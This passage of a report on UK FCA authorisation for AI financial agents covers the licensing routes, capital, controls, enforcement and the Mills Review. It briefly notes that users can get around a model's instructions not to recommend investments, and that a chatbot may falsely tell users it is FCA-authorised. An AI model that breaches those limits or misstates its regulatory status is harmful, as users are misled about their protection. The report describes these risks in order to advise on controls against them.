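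The FCA then has to be satisfied that the company meets the threshold conditions in Schedule 6 to FSMA, and will go on meeting them. For a firm that only the FCA supervises, there are five:

- **Location of offices.** A company incorporated in the UK must have its head office there. A Californian company will usually find it easier to set up a UK subsidiary than to apply itself.
- **Effective supervision.** The FCA must be able to supervise the business. A firm that can't reconstruct why its agent picked a particular lender will struggle here.
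- **Appropriate resources.** This covers money, but also people who know enough to run the service.
- **Suitability.** The FCA looks at the competence and integrity of the firm and the people who manage it.
- **Business model.** The firm's way of making money has to be sound and compatible with its customers' interests. An agent that earns £25 from one lender and nothing from the others will attract questions.

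How much capital a firm needs depends heavily on its activity. A firm that advises on investments or manages them, without holding clients' money, typically needs at least £75,000 or a quarter of its annual fixed overheads, whichever is higher. Some advisers qualify for a lower minimum, while larger firms can need more. Most credit brokers have no fixed minimum. The minimum for payment initiation is €50,000, which the Payment Services Regulations still state in euros. A company that only provides account information needs professional indemnity insurance instead.

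The overheads rule matters a great deal to a large technology company because it counts the overheads of the whole legal entity. A subsidiary with fixed overheads of £1.2 million a year would need £300,000. If the parent applied in its own name and had overheads of £400 million, it would need £100 million. So the parent has a strong reason to put the regulated features in a subsidiary. But the subsidiary must then actually provide those features, hold the customer contracts and have the power to make decisions. If it is only a name on the register, the parent may be carrying on the activity without a licence.

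The FCA must individually approve some of the people who run the firm under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. In a typical small firm these include the chief executive, other executive directors and the people in charge of compliance and money-laundering reports. This is awkward for a UK subsidiary whose AI agent is built by engineers abroad. A chief executive in London who hears about a model update after its release isn't really in charge of the service, so the subsidiary needs a right to block updates. The regime doesn't cover payment institutions, though the FCA still checks that their directors are fit for the job.

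The FCA has no separate test for the model. It says it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing frameworks, so evidence about the model has to support the ordinary conditions for authorisation. Useful evidence would include a list of every tool the agent can use, the limits that ordinary code enforces, test results for the version the company will launch, and a plan for when the supplier withdraws the model. A demonstration of the agent answering twenty questions well is much less useful, since the FCA will want to know how it behaves with a user who is confused, in debt or trying to trick it.

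### Fees, deadlines and provisional licences

The FCA charges application fees in bands. When it introduced the present system in January 2022, the bands ran from £250 to £200,000, including £2,500, £5,000 and £10,000. It has raised them since, and the current figures are in the fees manual in the FCA Handbook. The example company's fee will probably be thousands of pounds, much less than the cost of compliance staff. The FCA keeps the fee if it refuses the application.

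Section 55V of FSMA has long given the FCA six months to decide a complete application and 12 to decide an incomplete one. In 2025 the government announced it would cut these periods to four and ten months, and the FCA adopted the shorter ones as targets without waiting for legislation. For payments licences, the 2017 Regulations allow three months from a complete application and 12 from an incomplete one.

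If the example company submits a complete application for authorisation on 11 January 2027, the FCA's target date for a decision is 11 May and its six-month deadline is 11 July. If the FCA finds the application incomplete, perhaps because the company hasn't settled who can block a model update, the target moves to November and the deadline to January 2028, 12 months after the application. Submitting a complete application can therefore save a company far more time than any reform of the deadlines could.

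The government also announced a plan in 2025 for provisional licences, which would let early-stage firms carry on some regulated business for a limited time, under lighter conditions, while they worked towards full authorisation. This could suit an agent whose risks are hard to judge before anyone uses it. But the plan needs a change to FSMA, so the example company shouldn't include a provisional licence in its launch plan until the legislation is in force and the FCA is accepting applications.

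### Becoming an appointed representative

An appointed representative can carry on regulated business without its own licence because an authorised firm, called the principal, has accepted responsibility for that business in writing. Section 39 of FSMA exempts the representative from the general prohibition for that business. If the representative gives a customer bad advice while carrying it on, the principal is responsible as though it had permitted the advice.

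This can be much quicker than an application. The principal has to check the company and give the FCA 30 days' notice before the appointment takes effect. It usually charges a fee or takes a share of the revenue, and it needs enough control to supervise what the company does. A principal can train human sales staff and listen to their calls, but if an agent changes every fortnight, the principal would have to test each release, and many principals don't have anyone who could do that.

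The route has limits that are easy to miss:

- An appointed representative can advise, arrange investments and broke credit, but it can't manage investments. An agent with discretion over a portfolio needs another route.
- The exemption covers only the business the principal has accepted. If that is credit broking and the agent recommends ABC Global, the company is advising without authorisation.
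- A company with its own FSMA authorisation generally can't also be an appointed representative. There is an exception for firms with only a limited permission for consumer credit. The example company couldn't, for instance, get a full credit broking licence for its loans and borrow another firm's licence for its funds.
- The exemption doesn't extend to payment services. A payments firm can register the company as its agent instead, and this can run alongside an appointment under FSMA.

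The Treasury said in 2025 that it planned to require firms to get a specific permission before acting as principals. That would probably leave fewer firms willing to take on an unfamiliar AI product.

### Leaving the regulated step to a partner

In a partnership, the licensed firm provides the regulated service to the user in its own name, while the technology company provides the chat window, the reminders and the explanations. The arrangement only works if the technology company stops before the regulated step. A contract that calls the partner "the regulated provider" does not help if the company's agent has already chosen the fund or filled in the application.

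This can work for funds if the agent passes the user to a licensed independent adviser, who asks their own questions and sends a recommendation under their own name. The agent may show that recommendation in the chat, as long as it adds no endorsement.

The same design does not work for loans, because the introduction is itself credit broking. For the £3,000 loan, the company must get its own permission, become an appointed representative, or build a feature that does not put the user in touch with anyone.

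For a managed portfolio, the partner has to make the investment decisions, not just place the trades. If a licensed manager runs the portfolio and the agent only reports what the manager did, the company has a good case that it is not managing investments.

Responsibility for errors is harder to assign when the two services share data. Suppose the agent tells the adviser that a user plans to retire in 2046, when the user said 2036, and the adviser recommends a fund that is too risky as a result. The adviser is responsible for its advice and arguably should have checked the date with the user, but the technology company caused the mistake. Their contract needs to specify who confirms such details, and preferably the user should see them on the adviser's own screen before receiving any advice.

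The company also gives up some commercial control, because the partner can change its prices, refuse certain customers or withdraw. Albu reports that the FCA told companies to consider the operational resilience of their commercial partners as well as their own platforms, so the partner will probably want to inspect the agent.

### Removing or limiting features

The cheapest route is to launch without the regulated feature. With ordinary software, the company only has to leave the feature out, but with a general-purpose agent it also has to prevent the agent from carrying out the regulated activity.

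The company can start by instructing the model not to recommend investments, but users can often get around such instructions, so controls outside the model are more dependable. The company can block banking and loan application sites in the agent's browser, withhold the tool that sends orders, and use a plain database search to list funds. It can also keep stored information about the user's finances out of any answer that lists products.

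The company then has to test whether the controls work, and small tests provide limited evidence. If the agent gets through 600 independent test conversations without naming a fund as a good buy, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such recommendations is below 3 in 600, or 0.5%. With 200,000 conversations about money a month, that would still allow up to 1,000 recommendations. With 60,000 tests and no failures, that limit would fall to about ten. These estimates assume that the tests resemble what real users type, and the company has to repeat the tests after each model update.

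A narrower product also has to stay useful. People who want help with a pension may not be satisfied with an agent that only explains what a pension is, and the company will face pressure to loosen the controls gradually.

### Help before launch, and what testing does not permit

The FCA offers pre-application meetings, where its staff can explain what they expect and point out obvious gaps, but they won't decide the application in advance. Firms with an unusual product can also use Innovation Pathways, which helps them understand how regulation applies to it, or the Regulatory Sandbox, which lets them test it in a controlled environment.

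According to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026), 92% of the firms were using the services for the first time, and 37% of applications involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. About a third of applications crossed traditional sectors, as an agent that handles both payments and investments would.

Two further AI Lab services matter for agents. The Supercharged Sandbox is for companies that are still experimenting, and AI Live Testing is for those ready to use a system in the market. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) makes the same distinction. On 19 November the FCA (2026) added a collection of examples of how financial firms have adopted AI.

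The FCA's planned Agentic Policy Sprint is for firms, policymakers and technology providers. Stan reports that it had no date as of 24 November, though companies could already register interest. Participants in a sprint can influence policy and hear how the FCA is thinking, but they can't get a ruling on their own product there.

This help may still be hard to use. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* welcomes the FCA's initiatives but finds that the main problem is now their accessibility, consistency and practical application. This is likely to be a bigger problem for a technology company without a compliance department than for a bank.

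None of these services suspends the general prohibition in section 19 of FSMA. The FCA can waive or modify many of its own rules for a test, but it can't waive the prohibition. An unlicensed company that wants to test a regulated feature on real customers needs authorisation first, even if the test involves only 50 people over six weeks. The Regulatory Sandbox can help the company get a restricted authorisation, which limits it to the test and is easier to get than a full licence. The FCA can lift the restrictions later if the company meets the remaining conditions.

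A company can learn a lot without real customers, for example by running the agent on invented bank records and simulated portfolios. If it uses volunteers who manage pretend money but the agent recommends real funds, a volunteer could follow the recommendation with their own savings, and the company may have advised them. Using invented fund names avoids this risk.

A place in a testing programme isn't an endorsement either, so a company that advertised its agent as "FCA tested" would mislead users about their protection.

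### What a licence requires of an agent

Once the company has a licence, the FCA's rules apply to what the agent does for customers. The most general is the Consumer Duty. Albu summarises it as requiring a firm to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA also says that products must meet the needs of their target customers and provide fair value.

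For the loan feature, this means checking results as well as conversations. The agent might explain every loan clearly and still send most people with a short credit history to a lender charging 39%, when another on the panel would have charged 22%. Nobody would notice this from reading individual chats, so the firm would have to compare outcomes across groups of customers, find the cause and correct it. The fund feature brings more specific duties. Before making a personal recommendation, the firm has to find out enough about the customer's knowledge, finances and goals to judge whether the investment is suitable.

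Senior managers answer for the models in their area, according to Stan. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business, but it must show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager doesn't need to explain the model's mathematics, but should know what the model may do, what could go wrong, who is watching it and how to stop it. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the rules for senior managers and the Consumer Duty to remain unchanged, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

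Addleshaw Goddard note that the outsourcing rules already apply to AI. A firm that rents its model needs enough information from the supplier to oversee it. This can be hard to get when the firm is a small customer of one of a handful of AI companies. The supplier may offer only standard terms, with no right of inspection and a few months' notice before it retires a model. The firm can at least stay on a fixed version of the model, test the replacement before switching and keep a second model ready.

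CMS suggest a good test of resilience, which is whether the firm can suspend the agent without disrupting its regulated services. If the agent is the only way to sell a holding, switching it off traps customers in their investments. If customers can also sell through a simple web page or by telephone, the firm can stop a faulty agent within minutes. Payment institutions face stricter resilience rules than small investment advisers. They have to identify their important services, set the longest disruption customers could tolerate and show that they can stay within it.

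Monitoring has to keep up with the agent's speed. A person might mis-sell thirty loans before a monthly review, while an agent could mis-sell thirty thousand. Automatic limits, such as a pause if applications to one lender double in an hour, will probably be more useful than a larger team reading transcripts.

### The FCA's paper on good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of firms using AI well and badly. The examples come from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and the AI Lab. The paper responds to firms that liked the FCA's promise of no special AI rules, but had complained for some time that it was hard to tell how the existing rules applied to new situations. A committee of MPs had recommended practical guidance by the end of the year.

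In a summary included in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins identifies three main subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of the result. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

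On 30 November, the FCA called for clear limits on agents. These could resemble the limits in an earlier FCA review of advanced AI in firms' cyber defences. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists limits on what a model is permitted to do, human approval for riskier actions, and controls over access to sensitive systems and data. A personal agent with similar limits might read balances freely, pay known suppliers up to £200, and ask before paying anyone new.

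Examples of good practice aren't rules, and a firm can meet its duties in another way. But firms will find them hard to ignore, because supervisors can now compare firms against a published standard. In October, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA would act on failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. This is a prediction, and some of the lawyers advise on such cases, but Latham & Watkins also expects closer supervision.

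The example company would be joining an industry that already uses a lot of AI. The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms every two years, and Latham & Watkins noted that the fourth survey was due in 2026. In the third, from November 2024, 75% of firms were using AI and another 10% planned to within three years, according to BCLP. Foundation models, the general-purpose kind behind most agents, made up 17% of uses, and only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decision-making. These figures very likely understate current use, since DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports new research showing growing dependence on AI. They still suggest that the FCA's supervisors have had few years of comparable cases to learn from when assessing an agent that acts alone.

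### A route for the example agent

The example company should launch a narrower product, use a licensed payments firm for the two features that need one, and apply for its own FSMA authorisation at the same time.

| Feature | At launch | After authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining savings products | Full feature | No change |
| Reading bank accounts | As the registered agent of a licensed provider | The same, or its own registration |
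| Paying bills | Through the same provider, with the user approving each payment | Limits that the bank enforces, where available |
| Recommending a fund | Complete, factual lists with no opinions and no way to buy | Named recommendations, with permission to advise |
| Applying for a £3,000 loan | Explanations and public rates, with no links or deals with lenders | Applications, with permission for credit broking |
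| Rebalancing £10,000 | Not available | The user's own fixed rule, with permission to arrange or deal |

The payments partner makes sense because people will probably use bill payments and balances every week, and a partner is already connected to the banks. The company loses some revenue and has to let the partner inspect its agent, but it can launch without first building a payments firm.

Becoming an appointed representative could bring the loan and fund features forward by several months. But the company would need one principal with permission for both, or two principals willing to share it, and they would have to approve every significant change to the model. The appointment would also have to end when the company's own authorisation began. By contrast, an appointment would probably be the best choice for a start-up that offered only loans and had six months of money left.

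The company should hold off on discretionary management even after it has its licence, because this feature brings the heaviest duties of the six and a single mistake could affect thousands of portfolios at once. Users can get much of the benefit by setting a rule that ordinary code carries out. If the company later wants its model to choose the trades, it can apply to vary its permission and support the application with a year or two of records from the simpler service.

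## What happens to a company that operates without authorisation

According to Stan, the FCA warned in November that it would step in against unauthorised services if necessary, saying it wanted to guard against scams and make sure consumers get support and redress. It did not name a company, announce a case or set a deadline, but the general prohibition already applies to any agent offered in the UK.

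By early December 2026, the FCA had not announced action against any AI agent provider for operating without authorisation. It may be pressing some providers privately, since it is already talking to companies that plan to launch. For now, the best guides to the risk are the legislation and how the FCA has treated other unauthorised businesses.

### Criminal offences

The table sets out the main breaches and what can follow from each.

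| What the company did | Maximum criminal penalty | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on a regulated activity without authorisation | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both (FSMA section 23) | Users can undo contracts; injunction; restitution |
| Claimed to be authorised or exempt | Six months in prison, a fine or both (section 24) | Injunction |
| Communicated an unlawful financial promotion | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both (section 25) | Customers can undo the resulting contracts (section 30); injunction; restitution |
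| Provided payment services without a licence | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both (Payment Services Regulations, regulation 138) | Injunction; restitution |
| Had a licence but went outside its permissions | None, except for some lending and debt collection | FCA fines and restrictions; some customers can sue |

Directors can go to prison if their company operates without authorisation. Under section 400 of FSMA, a director or manager is also guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect.

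The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the company knew it needed authorisation. Under section 23 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the company has a defence if it shows that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. For an AI agent, this probably means a written classification of each feature, legal advice on the doubtful ones, controls outside the model and fresh tests after every update. A company that did all this for its January release but then added eight lenders in March without consulting anyone would struggle to use the defence for the loan feature.

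A chatbot could easily cause a company to breach section 24, which covers a company that describes itself "in whatever terms" as authorised, or behaves in a way that people are reasonably likely to understand as a claim to be authorised. Users will ask the agent whether the FCA regulates it, and a language model may answer yes. The company has the same due diligence defence, but it would be safer to have ordinary code answer that question with fixed text. If the false claim is on public display, such as a badge on a website, the maximum fine increases with each day it stays there.

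For an unlawful promotion, the company has an additional defence if it believed on reasonable grounds that an authorised firm had prepared or approved the content. This defence is unlikely to help if the AI model rewrote the content after the firm approved it.

The offence of providing payment services without a licence has its own due diligence defence. The Payment Services Regulations don't seem to have an equivalent of the FSMA rules that let users undo contracts, so if an unlicensed agent paid a user's bills correctly, the user probably can't reclaim the payments just because the agent was unlicensed.

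### Injunctions and restitution

The FCA can fine an authorised firm for breaking its rules, but it has to go to court when an unlicensed company breaches the general prohibition. Under section 380 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the court can order a company to stop a breach, prevent a likely one, take steps to put matters right or leave its assets where they are. If the company runs an AI agent, the order might require it to switch off the agent's fund recommendations for UK users.

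Section 382, *Restitution orders*, allows the court to order a company that has profited from the breach, or caused others a loss by it, to pay the FCA whatever sum the court considers just. The FCA then passes the money on to those affected. Both sections also cover people who were "knowingly concerned" in the breach, which could include an executive who approved the feature after reading a lawyer's warning.

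The FCA can ask for several of these remedies at once, as it did in a case about companies that bought people's homes and rented them back. In the judgment, published by The National Archives, the High Court had to decide whether the companies had breached sections 19 and 21, whether two individuals were knowingly concerned in the breaches, whether the contracts were unenforceable and whether to order remedial steps.

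### Authorised firms that exceed their permissions

An authorised firm that acts outside its permissions faces much lighter legal consequences than a company without authorisation. Under section 20 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, it has breached an FCA requirement, but it has generally not committed an offence and its contracts remain valid. Certain customers who lose money can sue for the breach.

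If an authorised credit broker's AI agent starts managing share portfolios, the FCA can fine the firm or restrict its business, but can't prosecute it under section 23. It can prosecute an authorised firm that carries out certain consumer credit activities, such as lending and collecting debts, without the right permission. A firm that lends without that permission may also be unable to enforce the loans.

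The FCA can also act faster against authorised firms, because it can often restrict them without going to court. The FCA's *Enforcement data* for the year to March 2026 lists 321 voluntary requirements, in which firms agreed to limits on their business, and 13 cases where the regulator imposed measures on its own initiative. In one case it stopped an e-money firm from providing payment and e-money services and required it to return customers' funds.

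The lawyers whose October warnings about AI failings appeared in Law360 were discussing financial companies, not unlicensed technology providers. They expected the FCA to use both supervision and enforcement, so a licensed firm could be in trouble over a badly controlled agent even if its permissions cover every feature.

### When users can undo their contracts

Section 26 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* makes a contract unenforceable against the user if the company made it while carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation, and making or performing the contract is part of that activity. The user can recover the money they paid under the contract, plus compensation for any loss from having paid it, without waiting for the FCA to act.

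Section 27 may let a user undo a contract with a licensed firm, such as an investment platform, if they signed up because of something an unlicensed agent said or did in the course of a regulated activity. Russell Adams used this section against his pension provider. Section 30 gives users similar rights over contracts that result from an unlawful promotion.

The company or platform can ask the court to let it enforce the contract or keep the money, and the court may allow this if it is "just and equitable". Under section 28, the court must consider whether the unlicensed company reasonably believed it was acting lawfully. If the claim is against a licensed firm under section 27, the court instead considers whether that firm knew about the breach.

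In a commercial dispute published by The National Archives, the claimant faced a defence based on section 26. It argued first that it had carried on no regulated activity, then that the contract was not part of any such activity, and finally that the court should enforce the contract even if both of those arguments failed. The provider of an AI agent would probably make the same arguments in the same order.

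### 2,000 users and a fund that falls 20%

Suppose the example company has no licence and its agent recommends ABC Global to 2,000 users, who each invest £1,500 through it. The fund then falls by 20%. The users invested £3 million in total and have lost £600,000, or £300 each. They have also paid the company £120,000 in subscriptions, or £60 each.

How much users can recover depends on who received their £1,500. If they paid it to the company, which then bought the units for them, they can claim the full £1,500 back under section 26. They have to return the units, now worth £1,200, so each user is £300 better off. If everyone claims, the company pays out £3 million, receives units worth £2.4 million and bears the whole £600,000 loss. Users may also recover their subscriptions and receive some compensation for the interest they would have earned elsewhere.

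More likely, the money went straight to a licensed platform. In that case, users can probably recover only their £60 subscriptions from the company under section 26, because they didn't pay the £1,500 under their contract with it. To recover the investment, they would have to claim against the platform under section 27.

| Claim | Who pays | Gain for each user | Total for 2,000 users | If the court uses its discretion |
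|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 26, where the company took the £1,500 | The company | £300, plus the £60 subscription | £720,000 | Possibly nothing |
| Section 26, where the money went to a platform | The company | £60 | £120,000 | Possibly nothing |
| Section 27 | The platform | £300 | £600,000 | Possibly nothing, especially if the platform didn't know of the breach |
| Section 382, on the FCA's application | The company | A share of the sum ordered | Whatever the court considers just | The court sets the amount |

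These amounts leave out interest, and users can't recover the same loss twice.

The platform's position depends partly on its relationship with the agent. If it gave the company a connection to its systems without checking whether the company was authorised, it will find it harder to persuade a court to treat it leniently. If the agent opened the account through an ordinary browser, the platform may not have known that an agent was involved. A user who already had an account before using the agent may also have a weaker claim, because the agent didn't cause them to open it.

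The company's own request for leniency would depend on what it did before launch. If it had detailed legal advice that its agent only provided factual lists, and the model named a best fund because of a fault that its tests had missed, a court might accept that it reasonably believed it did not need authorisation and let it keep some or all of the money. A court is much less likely to do so for a company that advertised fund recommendations after the FCA's November statement and assumed that calling itself a technology provider was enough.

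Selling units before claiming could reduce what a user recovers under section 28. Once the units have passed to someone else, the Act counts them at their value when the user received them. A user who received units worth £1,500 and sold them for £1,200 might therefore have to give credit for £1,500, which would cancel out the refund. Compensation might make up the difference, but it would be sensible to get advice before selling.

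The rules also favour users because the contract is unenforceable only against them, so users whose investments did well can keep them. If the agent had chosen a fund that rose by 20% for half of the users and one that fell by 20% for the other half, the users as a group would have lost nothing. But the 1,000 who lost money could still claim £300,000 between them, and the company couldn't ask the others for their gains.

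Users could also bring an ordinary claim that the company failed to use reasonable care and skill. They would have to show that the recommendation was careless. A 20% fall in the fund's value wouldn't be enough to show this, because good funds fall too.

### The £3,000 loan

Loans follow slightly different rules. If the unlicensed agent arranges a £3,000 loan with a licensed lender, section 27 can make the loan unenforceable, but only if the lender knew beforehand that the company had some involvement. A lender that pays the company £25 for each borrower clearly knows of its involvement.

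The FCA, not a court, then decides whether the lender can enforce the loan. As the Act is worded, the duty to hand back what was received applies to investments but not to borrowers, so the lender could in principle lose the whole £3,000. The FCA can attach conditions to its decision and would probably try to avoid giving borrowers a windfall. Still, a lender with 10,000 such loans would be risking £30 million, which is a good reason to check the company's licence before connecting to its agent.

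### From the Warning List to court

The FCA's first public step against an unauthorised business is usually to add it to the Warning List. The FCA may also write to the business and ask it to stop. Actuarial Post's *FCA cracks down on illegal promotions and market abuse* reports that the FCA issued 2,329 warnings about unauthorised or potentially fraudulent firms in 2025, up from 2,240 in 2024.

The FCA can then try to cut the business off from its customers. In 2024 it removed or blocked more than 1,600 websites and worked with Google and Apple to take down over 50 apps, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA shuts 1,600 websites as crackdown on financial crime intensifies*. It may also announce that it has opened an investigation. Mondaq's *FCA enforcement watch and beyond* notes that the regulator now has wider scope to name firms it suspects of unauthorised activity.

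Few warnings can lead to a full investigation. The FCA opened 33 enforcement operations across all types of misconduct in 2025/26. Even if all of them had concerned firms on the Warning List, that would be about one operation for every 70 warnings. The FCA closed 36 operations that year, 16 of them without further action.

Cases can also take a long time. Of the 59 operations that had passed the investigation stage by March 2026, 39 were more than five years old. That count includes criminal cases that stay open after a conviction while the FCA recovers money. The FCA says it is getting faster, and points to ten operations that produced a public outcome within 16 months.

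The FCA secured 17 criminal convictions in 2025/26, up from five the year before. These include fraud and insider dealing cases, so the rise doesn't show that the FCA is prosecuting more companies just for lacking authorisation.

Some earlier cases show what can happen:

- Dharam Prakash Gopee received a prison sentence of three and a half years in 2018 for lending money illegally.
- In 2020 the High Court ordered Avacade, an unauthorised pensions business, and others involved to pay about £10.7 million in restitution. The Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal the following year.
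- In 2021 the director behind the WhatsApp trading signals had to hand over £530,695.
- Olumide Osunkoya received a four-year sentence in 2025 after running a network of crypto cash machines without registration. Some of his offences involved forgery and criminal property, so the sentence wasn't only for the missing registration.

The defendants were individuals and fairly small businesses, and some had done much more than misjudge whether they needed authorisation. A court would probably be more lenient in a criminal case against a large company that had applied the law carefully and got one feature wrong, but the company's size would make the civil claims larger.

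The FCA can learn about breaches from whistleblowers as well as from customer complaints. Its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* says that information from whistleblowers led to enforcement action over breaches of sections 19 and 21. An AI company's engineers may know how the agent handles requests for fund recommendations, and their messages about it could become evidence that the company knew too.

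### HTX and the reach of UK law

The FCA's case against HTX, a crypto exchange formerly called Huobi, is the best recent test of what the regulator can do about an overseas company. The case concerned financial promotions, not the general prohibition. CMS's *Global cryptoexchange sued by UK regulator for breaching financial promotions rules* describes it as the first enforcement action of its kind since the UK extended the promotion rules to cryptoassets in October 2023.

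The FCA warned consumers about HTX that same month, but the exchange kept advertising to people in the UK. On 21 October 2025 the FCA issued a claim in the High Court, though it had difficulty identifying who was responsible. Freeths' *Crypto promotions under fire* explains that the defendants were Huobi Global S.A., a Panamanian company, and several groups of "Persons Unknown", including the exchange's operators, its future controllers and people who promoted it on social media. In February 2026 the court let the FCA serve the claim abroad and by alternative means.

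The FCA also acted against HTX outside court before any judgment. According to Vixio, it asked social media companies to block the exchange's accounts for UK users and asked for its apps to be removed from the UK Google and Apple app stores.

In October 2026 the FCA (2026) announced that it had secured undertakings to the High Court that the crypto exchange HTX would not knowingly promote its services unlawfully to UK consumers. HedgeCo.Net's *HTX Exited the U.K. After Settling the FCA's Case Over Illegal Crypto Promotions* (2026) reports that the undertakings run until 21 October 2031 and cover HTX's website, apps and social media. UK consumers can no longer open accounts or deposit money. The settlement is confidential. HTX admitted no wrongdoing and said it had arranged to leave the UK well before the settlement.

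The FCA got the main thing it wanted, but this took three years from its first warning. The published terms mention no fine or compensation. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether HTX broke the law. It is also hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed to HTX's departure, which HTX says it had already planned.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how encouraging this is. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA enforcement against global crypto exchange HTX* argued that a claim can deter other overseas companies even if any resulting order is hard to enforce, and that a judgment would help the FCA work with app stores and social media platforms. Law360's *Binance and HTX Signal Regulatory Enforcement Priorities* argued that the exchange's departure also showed the limits of cross-border enforcement. Both views seem right, since the FCA could make it harder for HTX to reach new UK customers but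 had much less power over a company and people abroad.

### What users lose

People who use an unlicensed agent usually can't take a complaint about it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms without charging the consumer. They also can't normally claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which can pay customers when an authorised firm fails owing them money. For investment claims, the scheme pays up to £85,000 per person for each failed firm.

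In the example, a user with £300 at stake would have to sue the company, perhaps in another country, or hope that the FCA acted. If the company went out of business, users would have to claim alongside its other creditors. With an authorised adviser, they could have complained to the ombudsman about unsuitable advice and, if the adviser had gone out of business, claimed from the compensation scheme. Neither the ombudsman nor the scheme would cover a 20% fall caused only by the market.

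Users may still have some protection if licensed firms are involved. They can complain about what the bank, the platform or the fund manager did, and the compensation scheme may cover the platform if it fails. Protection also varies between licensed services. For example, customers of a licensed payment firm can generally go to the ombudsman, but the compensation scheme does not cover the firm's failure.

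Many people probably do not know any of this. According to Finance Magnates, the Mills Review found that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and that roughly nine million UK adults already ask AI apps financial questions.

The FCA (2024) offers a Firm Checker, where anyone can see whether a firm is authorised and has permission for the service they want. Both checks matter with a large technology group, because one subsidiary may have a payments licence, and a user who finds the group's name there could easily assume that the licence also covers fund recommendations.

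### How likely is enforcement against a large overseas company?

An early criminal prosecution of a large technology company over its AI agent seems unlikely. The case would be expensive and uncertain, since the court would have to decide how laws written for people and ordinary software apply to a language model. The company could also argue that it had taken legal advice and was talking to the FCA. Prosecutors would have a much easier case if the company had ignored a written warning, lied about having a licence or kept a feature running while users were losing money.

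The FCA is more likely to put pressure on the company privately. It would probably ask the company to explain the feature and then to remove or limit it for UK users, and the public might never hear about it. Most large companies would rather switch off fund recommendations in one country than defend them in court. If the company refused, the FCA could publish a warning and apply for an injunction.

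In some ways the FCA can act more easily against a large company than it could against HTX. A large company probably has a UK office, staff and bank accounts, and its managers are publicly known. It may have a UK subsidiary that the FCA already supervises, or it may want authorisation later, in which case the FCA would consider its record. But the threat of removing its app from the app stores is weaker if the company owns one of the stores or has built the agent into its phones.

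The company's business partners may act before the FCA does. A lender, for example, can end its connection to the agent in an afternoon without proving anything in court. Banks, lenders and investment platforms risk having to undo their own contracts if they take customers from an unlicensed agent, and on 24 November the FCA reminded licensed firms that they remain responsible for their own compliance.

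A company that is unlikely to be prosecuted can still face large claims from users. If an agent with two million UK users gave 1% of them unauthorised advice and each could claim £300, the company or its partners would face claims of up to £6 million. The users could bring those claims even if the FCA never opened a case.

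## Proposals to change which AI services are regulated

The correct classification of a company's agent may change before the agent launches. The Treasury can add an activity to the Regulated Activities Order, as it did this year with targeted support, and the FCA can rewrite its guidance on existing activities. Neither has to tell the companies affected, so companies have to follow these changes themselves. Some changes come quickly. The FCA had updated its October examples of good and poor AI practice by 1 December.

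Most of the current proposals come from the FCA's Mills Review. The FCA Board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA collected views between 26 January and 24 February 2026 and published the report on 6 July. Mills drew on 140 written submissions, the April consumer survey, focus groups, a comparison with other countries, and meetings with firms, technology companies, academics, consumer groups and regulators.

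This evidence is stronger on what people expect to do with AI than on the harm it has already caused. Mills also reported seeing no technology firm that wanted to make financial services a core business. That may still be true, but a company can need authorisation even if financial services are only a sideline, and by November the FCA was talking to companies that planned to launch personal agents.

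### Five levels of autonomy

The Mills review sorts AI services by how much they leave for the human to do. The first two columns of the table come from the review, and the last two show how current law applies to similar work by a company with no licence.

| Level and human role | Example in the review | Similar work with a fund | Similar work with an ordinary savings account |
|---|---|---|---|
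| 1. Operator | Summarises product terms | Not regulated | Not regulated |
| 2. Collaborator | Compares savings products as the user refines the request | May be advising, depending on how the AI narrows the list | Not regulated |
| 3. Consultant | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | Advising, if it recommends a particular fund | Not regulated |
| 4. Approver | Prepares an application or transfer for approval | Probably arranging | No FSMA authorisation, but a transfer may be a payment service |
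| 5. Observer | Carries out actions and logs them for review | Managing investments, if it chooses the trades | The same as level 4 |

The levels are useful for discussing risk, but they aren't a legal test. Whether a company needs authorisation depends at least as much on the product as on the agent's autonomy. An agent that recommends a fund can bring its company within the perimeter at level 3, while one that chooses savings accounts can reach level 5 without the company needing authorisation under FSMA.

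Mills warns that autonomous financial management may fall outside regulated advice. This gap is much wider for savings than for funds, because managing investments is also a regulated activity.

According to Mills, the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers work well at the first three levels, where a person still makes the decisions, but less well at levels 4 and 5. The perimeter, which separates regulated from unregulated activities, becomes hard to apply at lower levels, because a general-purpose chatbot can influence what someone does with their money without taking any action itself or clearly carrying on a regulated activity.

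### The recommended review of general-purpose AI

Mills considers the perimeter "broadly sound" because it covers activities regardless of the technology a company uses. The law firm Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that pressure on the perimeter comes mainly from general-purpose AI. Mills is also concerned that if AI companies start charging for referrals, selling places in answers or steering users to preferred firms, something very like broking could become established outside the perimeter before the FCA reacts.

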